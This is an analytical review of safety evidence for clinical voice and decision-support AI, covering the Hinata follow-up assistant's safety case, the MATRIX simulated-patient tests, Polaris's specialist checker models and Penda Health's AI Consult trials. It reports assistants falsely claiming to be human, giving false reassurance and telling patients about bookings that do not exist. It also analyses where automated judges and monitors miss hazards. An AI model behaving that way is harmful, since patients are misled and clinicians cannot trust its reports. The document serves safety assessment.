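The fallback is needed because a classifier can be confident when it is wrong. In a separate prototype, Aftab ran each sentence through a network several times, randomly switching off parts of it, and measured how much the results varied. The average uncertainty score was 0.098 for sentences like those the network had learned and 2.025 for unfamiliar ones. A monitor can use a gap that wide to decide when to ask again or bring in a person. The test covered 1,000 unfamiliar sentences, and what real patients say may be harder to separate into familiar and unfamiliar.

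The 90% thresholds look low when a patient's eyesight is at risk. If 1,000 patients mention a critical symptom, a classifier that just meets the requirement misses 100 of them. Aftab relies on other safeguards to catch these, mainly the confirmation of key symptoms, the summary read back at the end and the human reviewers. If we assume that patients' confirmations would catch 80 of the 100, the reviewers would have to catch the other 20.

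Twenty sentences per symptom are also too few to demonstrate a 90% recognition rate. Even if a model recognised all 20 in testing, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% under the formula for tests with no errors. The team did add examples as the product matured.

### The argument and the confidence in it

Aftab uses Goal Structuring Notation to argue that Hinata is acceptably safe for follow-up after an operation within a defined clinical pathway. Below this top claim, each hazard has its own goal. The goal for H-01 splits into four branches, one each for speech recognition, understanding, decision-making and response generation. Aftab develops the understanding branch in detail and leaves the others to separate modules, which a maker could replace without rewriting the whole argument.

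The understanding branch has two parts. One claims that the model meets its requirements, and cites recall from cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in turn), an F1 score and the tests with out-of-scope sentences. The other claims that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and cites the data log, the training report and conversations that patients agreed to share. Recall is the share of real cases that the model catches, and precision is the share of its positive results that are right. The F1 score combines them:

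F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some of the evidence does not quite match the requirements. An F1 score of 90% does not establish 90% accuracy, because the two measures count errors differently. The requirement to detect 90% of out-of-scope sentences becomes a goal to identify them "with at least 90 percent confidence", which is a different quantity. The chapter also names the test records but does not give their scores, which a hospital's safety officer would need before accepting the argument.

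Aftab adds confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust steps in the main argument. One justifies the list of five symptoms by citing the medical literature and clinicians. This is useful because Hinata would miss a patient whose dangerous symptom was not on the list, even if every part worked. The other justifies the split into four branches on the grounds that the parts work in sequence and each has its own safeguards.

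That second defence is weaker because the argument relies on the parts being functionally independent, yet the hazard tables list a wrong transcript as a source of errors in understanding. If the recogniser turns "I see flashes" into "I see fine", the classifier can work perfectly and still miss the symptom. A fuller safety case would need evidence about the whole chain, from recorded speech to the decision on referral.

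### What the interviewees thought

Aftab showed the hazards, requirements and diagrams to Hinata's chief technology officer, who had helped design it, and to two clinicians who knew the follow-up service, one of them a medical director. The technical interview lasted about 40 minutes and the clinical one about 30.

They found the hazards realistic. The medical director valued the safety case as a "governance wrapper" that a hospital board can use to satisfy itself that it has reduced the risks. The technology officer said it forces a team to think in a structured way. He thought a good spread of training data was probably the most fundamental part of safety, and pointed out that accepting only answers with more than 95% confidence still guarantees nothing.

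Both sides regarded human review as the final safeguard. The medical director wanted a safe fallback for every ambiguous answer, and the technology officer said that "ultimately it ends up with a person".

Aftab calls the review mandatory, but two reviewers look at a call only if the software was uncertain or the call is part of a routine sample. So they see a confident mistake only if the call is in the sample. If, to take an invented figure, they sampled 5% of calls, they would not see 95% of the confident mistakes. The patient might still catch the error in the summary, but would have to listen closely and object, and the same speech recogniser would have to process the objection.

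The interviews support the claim that people close to the product found Aftab's method useful, which is more modest than his conclusion that they strongly support the method. No patient took part, nobody independent tried to find flaws in the argument, and Aftab analysed the interviews alone.

### When a language model writes the replies

Aftab leaves language models to future work and argues that his method is a reusable foundation for them. This is true of the hazards, because a missed detachment does the same harm whatever software is used. The severity ratings, the summary read back to the patient and the supervisor's screen can also be reused, but much of the detailed argument for H-01 cannot.

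If a language model replaces the templates, the response branch of the safety case fails first. A clinician can read every sentence Hinata could speak from templates, but a language model can produce one that nobody has seen, such as "a few flashes are normal at this stage". The requirement that replies be clinically unambiguous then becomes a statistical claim about an endless set of sentences, which is hard to test.

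This also makes the guideword "commission" relevant. Aftab's table for response generation marks it "N/A", which is reasonable for a system that can only choose from a list. For a model that composes freely, unrequested advice and false reassurance would be among the first deviations to analyse. They lead directly to H-01, because a reassured patient may ignore a symptom that gets worse the next day.

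The model requirements also lose their meaning. Recall of intents is measured against a fixed list of intents, which a freely conversing model doesn't need. The fallback needs a confidence score for each interpretation, and a language model's statement that it is sure is not equivalent to such a score. The maker cannot apply the data requirements to a purchased model. One model may now handle the understanding, the decision and the reply, so three of the four branches merge and a single misunderstanding can affect all of them.

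A maker could keep most of the old safety argument by giving the language model a narrower job. The model would turn the patient's words into a form with five fields, each marked "yes", "no" or "unclear". A program would choose the next question from a template and apply the referral rule. Testers could then measure how often the model fills in each field correctly, and a nurse could review any field marked "unclear". The conversation would be stiffer, and patients might volunteer less information.

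### MATRIX: language models with simulated patients

Testing assistants that converse freely takes far more conversations than clinicians can read. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to produce and grade them. The team, which includes Habli, works mostly at York and at Ufonia, a company that develops clinical telephone assistants.

They began, like Aftab, with SHARD. For the task of taking a patient's history, they listed 17 kinds of patient input, such as a question about a symptom, small talk, an emergency or disagreement with the summary. They also listed 28 behaviours that a safe assistant should show, and applied the guidewords to each. This produced 40 hazardous scenarios, such as giving wrong advice in an emergency or falsely claiming to be human. AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist refined the list in workshops.

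One language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the patient, another plays the assistant, and a third judges whether the assistant behaved hazardously. In a workshop, 13 members of the public compared the simulated conversations with transcripts of real consultations, and in three of four comparisons most picked the simulated one as more realistic. But they disagreed about whether a realistic patient gives short, clear answers or vague ones. Even if the simulated patients sound realistic, they may not cover the range of real ones.

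To test the judge, Lim and colleagues made 240 written dialogues in ten areas of medicine. They generated 80 safe ones and had OpenAI's o1 model insert hazardous behaviour to create another 160. Ten clinicians labelled 24 dialogues each, and six models labelled all of them five times. The table gives four of the models:

| Judge | Hazardous dialogues caught | Safe dialogues passed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
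| Clinicians | 95% | 84% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 84% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 85% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 93% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 95% | 0.87 |

Lim and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. It agreed with the intended labels slightly more often overall than the clinicians did, and it missed almost no hazards. But those labels came from the way the dialogues were built. The test shows that the judge can find hazards that another language model inserted on request, which may be more obvious than those that arise by accident. Only one clinician read each dialogue, so the study could not measure how often two clinicians would disagree. Even a perfect record on 160 hazardous dialogues, each counted once, would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1.9%.

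### How the models performed

Five models then played the assistant in 14 of the 40 scenarios. Each model ran each scenario three times in each of the ten areas of medicine, which gave 420 dialogues per model and 2,100 in total.

The judge also condemns about 16% of safe dialogues, so the raw results are probably too harsh. If *s* is the true share of safe dialogues, the judge should pass

0.84 × s + 0.001 × (1 − s)

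of them. Solving for *s* gives the last column:

| Model as assistant | Dialogues passed by the judge | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3 70B | 47% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 24% |

The correction assumes that the judge errs as often on these dialogues as on the 240, which nobody has checked. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and the highest-scoring assistant. Models may give higher scores to text that resembles their own, so its lead of five percentage points over Claude is doubtful. A second judge from another company would have been an easy way to check this.

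The results by scenario matter more than the ranking. On average, the models did well at not pretending to be human (81%) and at not assuming things the patient had not said (73%). They correctly handled only 33% of emergencies outside the subject of the call and 18% of those within it. The judge's strictness cannot explain these low scores, since the same correction raises 18% only to about 21%. Emergencies are when an assistant on a follow-up call matters most, and they correspond closely to Hinata's H-01.

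All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may do much better, so the figures are no guide to how a product on sale today would perform. The scenarios are still useful. A maker could rerun them on a current model and publish the emergency results separately, because a good overall average can hide poor results in emergencies.

### An automated judge as evidence

The judge's great advantage is that it can assess many more dialogues than clinicians can. The clinicians took about five minutes per dialogue, so reading all 2,100 would take them 175 hours. An automated judge is sometimes wrong, but it is good enough for a maker to repeat the whole test each time its supplier changes the model. The maker can also use it to identify which scenarios fail most often and give those transcripts to clinicians.

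The judge is much harder to use for estimating how safe real calls are. Two thirds of the 240 dialogues were hazardous. Suppose that only 1% of real calls are. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 would be hazardous, and the judge would find practically all of them. It would also flag 16% of the 9,900 safe calls, about 1,580, so only about 6% of the flagged calls would be hazardous. GPT-4.1 as judge would raise about 690 false alarms but miss 8 of the 100 hazardous calls.

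The judge may still be worth using to choose which calls people should review. At five minutes each, the roughly 1,680 flagged calls would take 140 hours to review, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. The judge would check every call, including those in which the assistant was confidently wrong, so it would cover the gap in Hinata's review better than random sampling does. However, it works after the call, when the patient may already have acted on bad advice.

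Improving the judge would not close other gaps. It checks for listed hazards and may miss new ones. It reads text, so if the speech recogniser drops the word "not", the conversation still looks sensible and the judge passes it. The simulated patient, assistant and judge may also share blind spots, a problem McDermid and colleagues raised about models trained on the same data. If none of them has learned that a certain complaint is urgent, the simulated patient will not stress it, the assistant will not act on it and the judge will not flag the error.

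In a safety case, the judge's results therefore fit best under a narrow goal, such as "the assistant sends patients who report sudden loss of vision to emergency care". That goal needs its own confidence argument, in Aftab's sense. The maker would have to show how well this version of the judge detects this hazard in real transcripts. Clinicians would need to check a random sample of the calls it passed as well as those it flagged, because checking only the flagged calls would reveal false alarms but not missed hazards.

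### Delay, silence and interruption

Neither study measured delay, silence or interruption on the line. Lim and colleagues tested written dialogues and leave speech and timing to future work. In Aftab's tables, late speech recognition and late speech synthesis both lead to a longer wait for the patient. He proposes running two services and using whichever responds first. He gives no times in seconds, and his hazard log does not include the longer wait. Its entry for late referral, H-03, covers a supervisor who is slow to send the patient to hospital after the software has finished its task.

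Yet a delay could lead to H-01, because a patient who tires of the silences and hangs up after the second question is never asked about floaters and flashing lights. According to Aftab's table, the call also ends if the speech recogniser returns nothing. The hospital can make both cases fairly safe by treating these patients as unchecked and having a nurse ring them back the same day, but a car at speed has no fallback as convenient.

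Interruption is more dangerous, because the call can still look complete. A patient asked about symptoms might say "No, no pain", pause for a second, and add "but I keep seeing flashes". If the software treats the pause as the end of the answer, it moves on and may miss the second half. Under SHARD, a reply that starts too soon is an "early" deviation. Aftab's table marks "early" as not applicable to response generation, and the tables for speech recognition and synthesis have no entry for it.

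As with the freight agents, a longer wait before each reply would reduce such losses but slow the call. People recovering from eye surgery, many of them elderly, may also pause longer than people haggling over prices. A maker could measure these losses cheaply by taking recorded answers, inserting pauses of half a second to three seconds before the important word, playing the recordings down a telephone line, and counting how often the symptom reaches the final record.

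## Polaris: patient calls with several models checking one

Polaris, Hippocratic AI's telephone agent, runs its checks during the call, whereas the automated judge in MATRIX grades a conversation after it has ended. One language model talks to the patient while specialist models monitor the conversation for specific dangers, such as an overdose or a symptom that needs a nurse. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, whose models had over a trillion parameters in total. The current version, Polaris 6.0, has 7.4 trillion parameters and includes 30 specialist models, according to Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*.

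The company's early prototypes used a single model and got stuck at about 80% accuracy on clinical questions. Muppalla, Perkari and Jhaveri (2026), in *Voice, Safety, and Latency*, blame inconsistency more than lack of knowledge. The model might overlook a dangerous medicine at one point in a call and fail to pass on an urgent symptom at another. A bigger model had the same problem.

### One exchange, step by step

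In one of the examples from 2024, a patient reports taking 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day. That makes 4,800 mg, and the limit in the example is 3,200 mg. Polaris handles the statement like this:

1. A speech recogniser produces a transcript. Processing begins when the patient falls silent and starts again if the patient adds something.
2. The specialists read the transcript at the same time. A medication detector picks out "ibuprofen" and passes it to a dosage evaluator, which is another language model.
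3. The evaluator compares the dose with the patient's record or a table that physicians have approved, and returns "correct", "high" or "low".
4. Ordinary program code turns "high" into an instruction and adds it to the talking model's prompt.
5. The talking model words the reply. In the example, it warns that the dose could be harmful and asks the patient to hold for a nurse.
6. A synthesiser speaks the reply.

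The specialists in this design check what the patient said. The published algorithm sends the talking model's finished reply straight to the patient, so that model could still misstate or omit a specialist's warning. The talking model must also reconcile conflicting instructions. If one specialist supplies a comment on high blood pressure and another instructs it to inform the care team, it gives priority to informing the care team. It learned this priority from its training examples, and no fixed rule enforces it.

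### Which checks hold up the reply

In 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues concentrated on checks that finish before the reply. Waiting for every check becomes impractical as their number grows. If 30 checks are each on time in 99% of turns, and their delays are independent, all 30 are on time in only 0.99^30 = 74% of turns. The later versions therefore divide the work:

| When the check acts | Published examples | Effect of an error found |
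|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | Medication guidance | The system blocks the reply |
| Later in the call | Confirming that an appointment exists | The talking model corrects itself |
| After the call | A second check of appointments and forms | Staff phone the patient or correct the record |

Muppalla and colleagues call the checks in the first row "hard gates". They do not list which of the 30 specialists are gates.

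Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report that in 0.49% of audited scheduling interactions, the agent told patients about bookings that did not exist. A check during the call reduced this to 0.13%, and a check afterwards found the rest within minutes, early enough for staff to call the patients back.

Published response times cover the talking model and the whole system, but not the specialists. The talking model in Polaris 4 took a median of 400 ms to start its output. Hippocratic AI's design target was to start speaking within about a second, but its *Polaris 5.0* reports 2.1 seconds to first sound for Polaris 4.0 and 1.5 seconds for its successor. One small check adds 100 ms. When the patient answers with a single word, such as "no", a second model compares it with similar-sounding words. For the slowest 1% of replies, the 2026 paper reports a 40% improvement over Polaris 2.0 but doesn't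 give the delay in seconds. Neither that paper nor the 2024 one gives a deadline for the checks or the share that miss it.

### A warning that arrives one second late

Suppose the patient reports the ibuprofen dose, and Polaris starts speaking 1.5 seconds later with "Thanks for letting me know. Are you taking anything else?" The dosage evaluator returns "high" one second into this reply, when the patient has heard about three words. The design determines what happens next. The times below are measured from when the patient stops talking and assume that a new reply takes 0.6 seconds to prepare.

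| Design | Patient hears first words | Warning begins |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 3.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Stop in mid-sentence and start again | 1.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Correct on the next turn | 1.5 s | about 9 s |

The last row allows 3.5 seconds for the rest of the reply and its question, 2 seconds for the patient's answer, and 1.5 seconds before Polaris speaks.

With the gate, the patient never hears a reply that may sound like approval, which matters more if the reply begins with "That's fine". But the warning arrives no sooner than it would with an interruption, and the gate also delays replies about safe doses, here by a second each time. A short recorded phrase such as "Let me check that dose" would fill the silence without approving anything.

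A result that arrives after nine seconds can still be in time, because a patient who takes six doses a day has about four hours until the next one. The danger is that the patient feels reassured and hangs up before then. The company describes medication guidance as a hard gate, so Polaris should hold the reply in this example until the result arrives. A gate also needs a rule for when no result arrives, and the published descriptions do not give one. For a reported dose, transferring the call to a nurse would be a sensible default.

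A correction left for a later turn could also be deleted before the patient hears it. The 2024 design deletes specialists' messages once they seem out of date, so that old instructions don't clutter the talking model's prompt. That is reasonable for a question about parking, but if the same rule applied to an overdose warning, the warning could disappear because the patient had changed the subject. A safety case should require such warnings to stay in the prompt until the patient has heard them.

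### The company's tests with clinicians

For the 2024 evaluation, Hippocratic AI recruited more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians, all licensed in the United States, to pose as patients. They held 3,475 conversations with Polaris and rated the advice. Sixty of the nurses also had calls with human nurses, for comparison.

| Worst possible result of the advice | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians | Human nurses |
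|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing incorrect | 96.94% | 96.20% | 81.16% |
| Incorrect but harmless | 1.74% | 2.19% | 14.72% |
| Minor harm | 1.28% | 1.46% | 4.12% |
| Severe harm | 0.04% | 0.15% | none |
| Death | none | none | none |

There were so few conversations that the two severe-harm figures for Polaris probably represent one call each. The raters knew when they were talking to an AI, and the company left out participants whose first calls lasted under 20 turns, which could have removed some calls that went badly from the start. In a separate test with prepared statements, which is closer to the ibuprofen example, Polaris responded correctly to 82% of reported overdoses of over-the-counter medicines, compared with 38% for GPT-4.

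The next evaluation was much larger. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* covers over 307,000 calls that 6,234 clinicians made to four successive versions, up to Polaris 3.0. Bhimani (2025), chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, presents it as a method that the company developed. The clinicians flagged anything that worried them, the company's nurses assessed the flags, and physicians decided the difficult cases. An error that the clinician did not notice could therefore go uncounted.

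Correct advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 99.58% in the last. Advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% to zero, and advice that risked death from 0.05% to zero. The width of the published confidence interval implies about 60,000 test calls with the last version. By the formula for tests with no failures, severe errors could still occur in up to 1 call in 20,000, or 500 in 10 million.

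The company now reports a total of more than 775,000 test calls and says Polaris 6.0 gave correct advice 99.90% of the time, with no harmful errors. In the 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues compare newer versions with "human clinicians" who gave correct advice 81.16% of the time. That figure and the harm rates are identical to those for the human nurses in 2024, so the company seems to have reused the old results from a small group.

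Figures for a single version also vary widely with the test. The 2026 paper reports a medication error rate of 0.01% for Polaris 4, based on audits of real calls. Hippocratic AI's product page lists drug safety scores of 87.19% for the same version and 99.95% for Polaris 5.0. The results for Polaris 4 probably differ because most real calls contain no difficult medication problem, while a benchmark consists largely of them. The benchmark is more relevant to a patient who has just reported an overdose.

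Between June and August 2025, the share of connected calls that needed an immediate transfer to a nurse or a review within 24 hours fell from 3.4% to 0.77%. That saves nurses' time, provided the patients who needed help are still among the 0.77%. The company reports an error rate of 0.07% for these decisions but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all connected calls and every error was a missed patient, Polaris missed one patient for every 11 it referred.

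### Evidence from outside the company

The 2026 paper also cites a 13-month deployment at WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, with nearly 2 million conversations. The cited results cover workload, appointments and patients' ratings, which don't reveal missed symptoms. The study is not fully independent either, because Bhimani is one of its six authors.

Research on other chatbots gives reason for caution about using clinicians to play patients. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a test in which people used language models to work through medical scenarios written by doctors. They made no better decisions than people who searched online or relied on their own judgment, partly because they often did not know what information the model needed. A nurse playing a patient knows this, and so may mention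 a symptom, such as swollen ankles, that a real patient would leave out.

### Do more checkers multiply safety?

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a single model is a single point of failure, and that independent checks can catch what it misses. The arithmetic looks impressive. Suppose the talking model fails to react to 5% of dangerous doses, and each of two checkers misses 5% as well. If their errors are independent, all three fail together in

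0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

of cases, or 1 in 8,000. A third checker would make it 1 in 160,000.

But all of them read the same transcript. If the speech recogniser turns "800 milligrams six times a day" into "800 milligrams sometimes", every model can work perfectly and the overdose still goes unnoticed. Let *c* be the share of dangerous statements that the transcript makes look safe. The chance that all three models fail is then

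c + (1 − c) × 0.05³

With *c* at 1%, the result is 1.01%, or about 1 in 99. Even a hundred more checkers could not bring it below 1%.

Shared training has a similar effect. In 2024, the company trained the talking model and the specialists in tandem, largely on conversations in which nurses or actors played the patients. Wording that these people never used may be difficult for every model. Suppose 10% of patients describe an overdose in an unusual way, and each model misses 41% of these cases but only 1% of the others. Each still misses 5% overall, yet all three now fail together in

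0.1 × 0.41³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ = 0.69%

of cases, or 1 in 145. That is 55 times the rate for independent errors, although each model's own score is the same as before.

These rates are invented, but the same limit appears in the company's figures. In the 2026 paper, adding the specialists reduces medication errors from 3.1% to 0.01%, while errors in recognising medical speech stay at 7.3%. A measured rate for the whole system is much better evidence than a product of separate rates, because it includes any errors the models share. But the measurement has to use the original audio, because transcripts can hide the same mishearings. The company's retrospective reviews examine transcripts.

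More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each of 30 specialists wrongly flags a problem in 0.5% of turns, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 14% of turns will have at least one false alarm. A false alarm can delay a reply, confuse the talking model or send a healthy patient to a nurse.

A check is most useful when it uses different information or a different method from the model it checks. Reading the dose back ("So that's 800 milligrams, six times a day?") lets the patient catch a mishearing, and Polaris already does this before it records medication names and other important details. A few lines of ordinary code could multiply 800 by six and compare the result with the limit, without sharing a language model's weaknesses. A second speech recogniser could transcribe the same audio to check the first.

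The company could measure how much its checkers' errors overlap by playing 1,000 recorded overdose reports over a telephone line and logging each checker's result separately. If two checkers miss 50 reports each and their errors are independent, about two or three reports should be missed by both. If both miss the same 30, adding the second checker reduces the missed overdoses only from 50 to 30.

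## AI Consult: a background check during clinic visits in Kenya

AI Consult checks a clinician's typed notes during the visit, unlike the specialist models in Polaris, which check another language model. The clinician decides whether to act on its comments. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a randomised trial published in June 2026, the tool improved notes and treatment plans but brought patients no clear benefit.

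Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. She describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. After AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

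### What triggers a review

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the steps:

1. The clinician types in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and then leaves it.
2. The record system sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines, definitions of each colour and worked examples.
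3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, while the clinician carries on working.

| Signal | What appears | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | A ringing bell | Open it or ignore it |
| Red | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

A red alert interrupts the clinician but cannot block a treatment. The clinician may leave the entry as it is or change it, and a change triggers a new review.

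### Fitting the advice into the visit

The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, worked only when the clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of this version rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes they were confident about. The second version, from January 2025, therefore runs automatically.

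Penda first tried running the reviews when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. The review therefore needs to arrive before the clinician tells the patient what will happen next, and clinicians usually leave a field in the patient's record before that point. But some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. A faster model could not help them, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

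Other changes reduced waiting. Early versions had no green tick, so testers paused in case an alert was coming. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, judging that a quick response mattered more than the better answers a reasoning model might give on hard cases. When the tool went live, many simultaneous requests slowed it down, so engineers rewrote the software until responses averaged under three seconds. That average doesn't show how long the slowest of the more than 8,000 daily requests took.

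Testers also found a loop in which acknowledging one red alert triggered a review of the next, unfinished field, which produced another red alert. Penda fixed this before launch.

### The 2026 trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). The trial ran in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

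Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant, though Michigan Public reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures.

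The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The notes did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians assessed 2,000 visits, and the odds of their rating the care as appropriate were higher with the tool, by 74% for the diagnosis and 71% for the treatment plan. However, Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in several decisions they could count directly, such as antibiotics for fever, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. Some of these groups were small (315 feverish patients in all), so the counts could easily have missed a real change. The model cost about 4 cents per patient,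 less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics.

### Error rates in the 2025 study

The earlier study by Korom and colleagues covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic, so 57 had it and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had used AI Consult, rated the notes from 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, where a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

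The main results come from March and April. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 8.8 points | 32% (22–41%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 3.6 points | 10% (1–19%) |
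| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 5.5 points | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 7.2 points | 13% (7–18%) |

In other words, one treatment error was avoided for every 14 visits, but about half of the treatment plans still contained one.

The physicians judged only the clinicians' notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, so part of the improvement may be that they recorded more of what they would have done anyway. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement of 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The 2026 trial had funding from the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

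Patients reported similar results in both groups. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and callers reached only about 39% of patients.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. At those rates, a clinician seeing patients continuously for eight hours would see 29 instead of 37, a large drop for a busy clinic. In the trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

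### Before and after encouragement

Penda tracked how often a visit was "left in red", meaning that the last review in at least one category was still red. For clinicians without access to the tool, AI Consult ran invisibly so that Penda could calculate the same figure.

In February, both groups left 35 to 40% of visits in red. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) explains that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important these were. Some alerts were also unhelpful, such as those flagging missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

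From March, a respected colleague in each clinic coached the others, managers discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and each clinician in the AI group learned their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked. The rate fell to 20% in that group and stayed near 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7%, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%. Penda had also sped up the software and revised the prompts during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

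The 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is the better guide to ordinary use. The 2025 results show what the tool can achieve when managers are determined to make it work.

### Do clinicians defer to the tool or ignore it?

Critics of such tools predict either that busy people will accept whatever the computer suggests or that they will get so many warnings that they stop reading them. Penda's clinics provide evidence for both predictions.

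For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) recruited physicians to review 1,469 uses of the older, button-operated version. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of these (58%). In 547 cases, the clinician's first notes contained a safety concern, and the tool helped reduce the risk in only 118 of them (22%). Clinicians thus seemed to follow bad advice much more readily than good advice.

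The comparison is weaker evidence that clinicians deferred to the tool than it appears. When the team rechecked the 37 most serious cases of harmful advice, many were matters of judgement, and most involved the tool failing to object to a mistake that the clinician had already made. A clinician follows such advice by leaving the notes unchanged, but usually has to change them to follow good advice. A clinician who changed nothing would therefore score badly on both measures without deferring to the tool. In 62% of cases, the tool did not lead clinicians to make any changes. Some did adopt new mistakes, however, and in one published example the tool's advice led to an inappropriate antibiotic.

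Approval ratings are a poor guide to how clinicians use AI Consult. Obong'o and colleagues report that 99.5% of clinicians' ratings of the old version were positive, during a period that overlapped with the safety review.

The automatic version produced more measurable responses. In the trial, the six physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since they rated nearly all the advice as sound, the clinicians' usual mistake was probably following too little of it.

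Time pressure may be part of the reason. By the end of the 2025 study, 35% of visits in the AI group still started with a red alert in some category. A clinician seeing five or six patients an hour would therefore get at least one compulsory pop-up in about two of those visits. Each visit also produced seven or eight reviews in total. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians spent most of the extra time on visits with many reviews, where treatment errors also fell most. Clinicians in the trial spent hardly any extra time, which may be why they often followed only part of the advice.

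Korom and colleagues address alert fatigue by reserving interruptions for serious problems and coaching people to respond. On dependence, they argue that clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. This is good evidence that clinicians learned what the tool looks for, but it doesn't show how they would perform without it, and Obong’o and colleagues say they did not study dependence. Penda could test this by hiding the alerts from some experienced users for a month while the reviews continue in the background.

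Rewarding clinicians for clearing red alerts also creates a risk, because the model determines which alerts are red. By the end of the study, the most responsive tenth of clinicians left no visits in red. They might have been giving excellent care or obeying the model automatically, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The least responsive tenth had begun to leave more visits in red again, so both predictions could be true of different people in the same clinic.

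When the last treatment review was green, the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. For investigations, the colour made no difference to the error rate. A clinician who takes a green signal as approval will be wrong fairly often, even allowing for disagreement among the raters.

### What the evidence supports in a safety case

A safety case for Penda's clinics could claim that AI Consult improves documented diagnoses and treatment plans. Two randomised comparisons support this, which is more evidence than most assistants of this kind have. The claim might not hold in a rural clinic with poor internet or a hospital with different patients, and it would need new evidence if Penda replaced GPT-4o.

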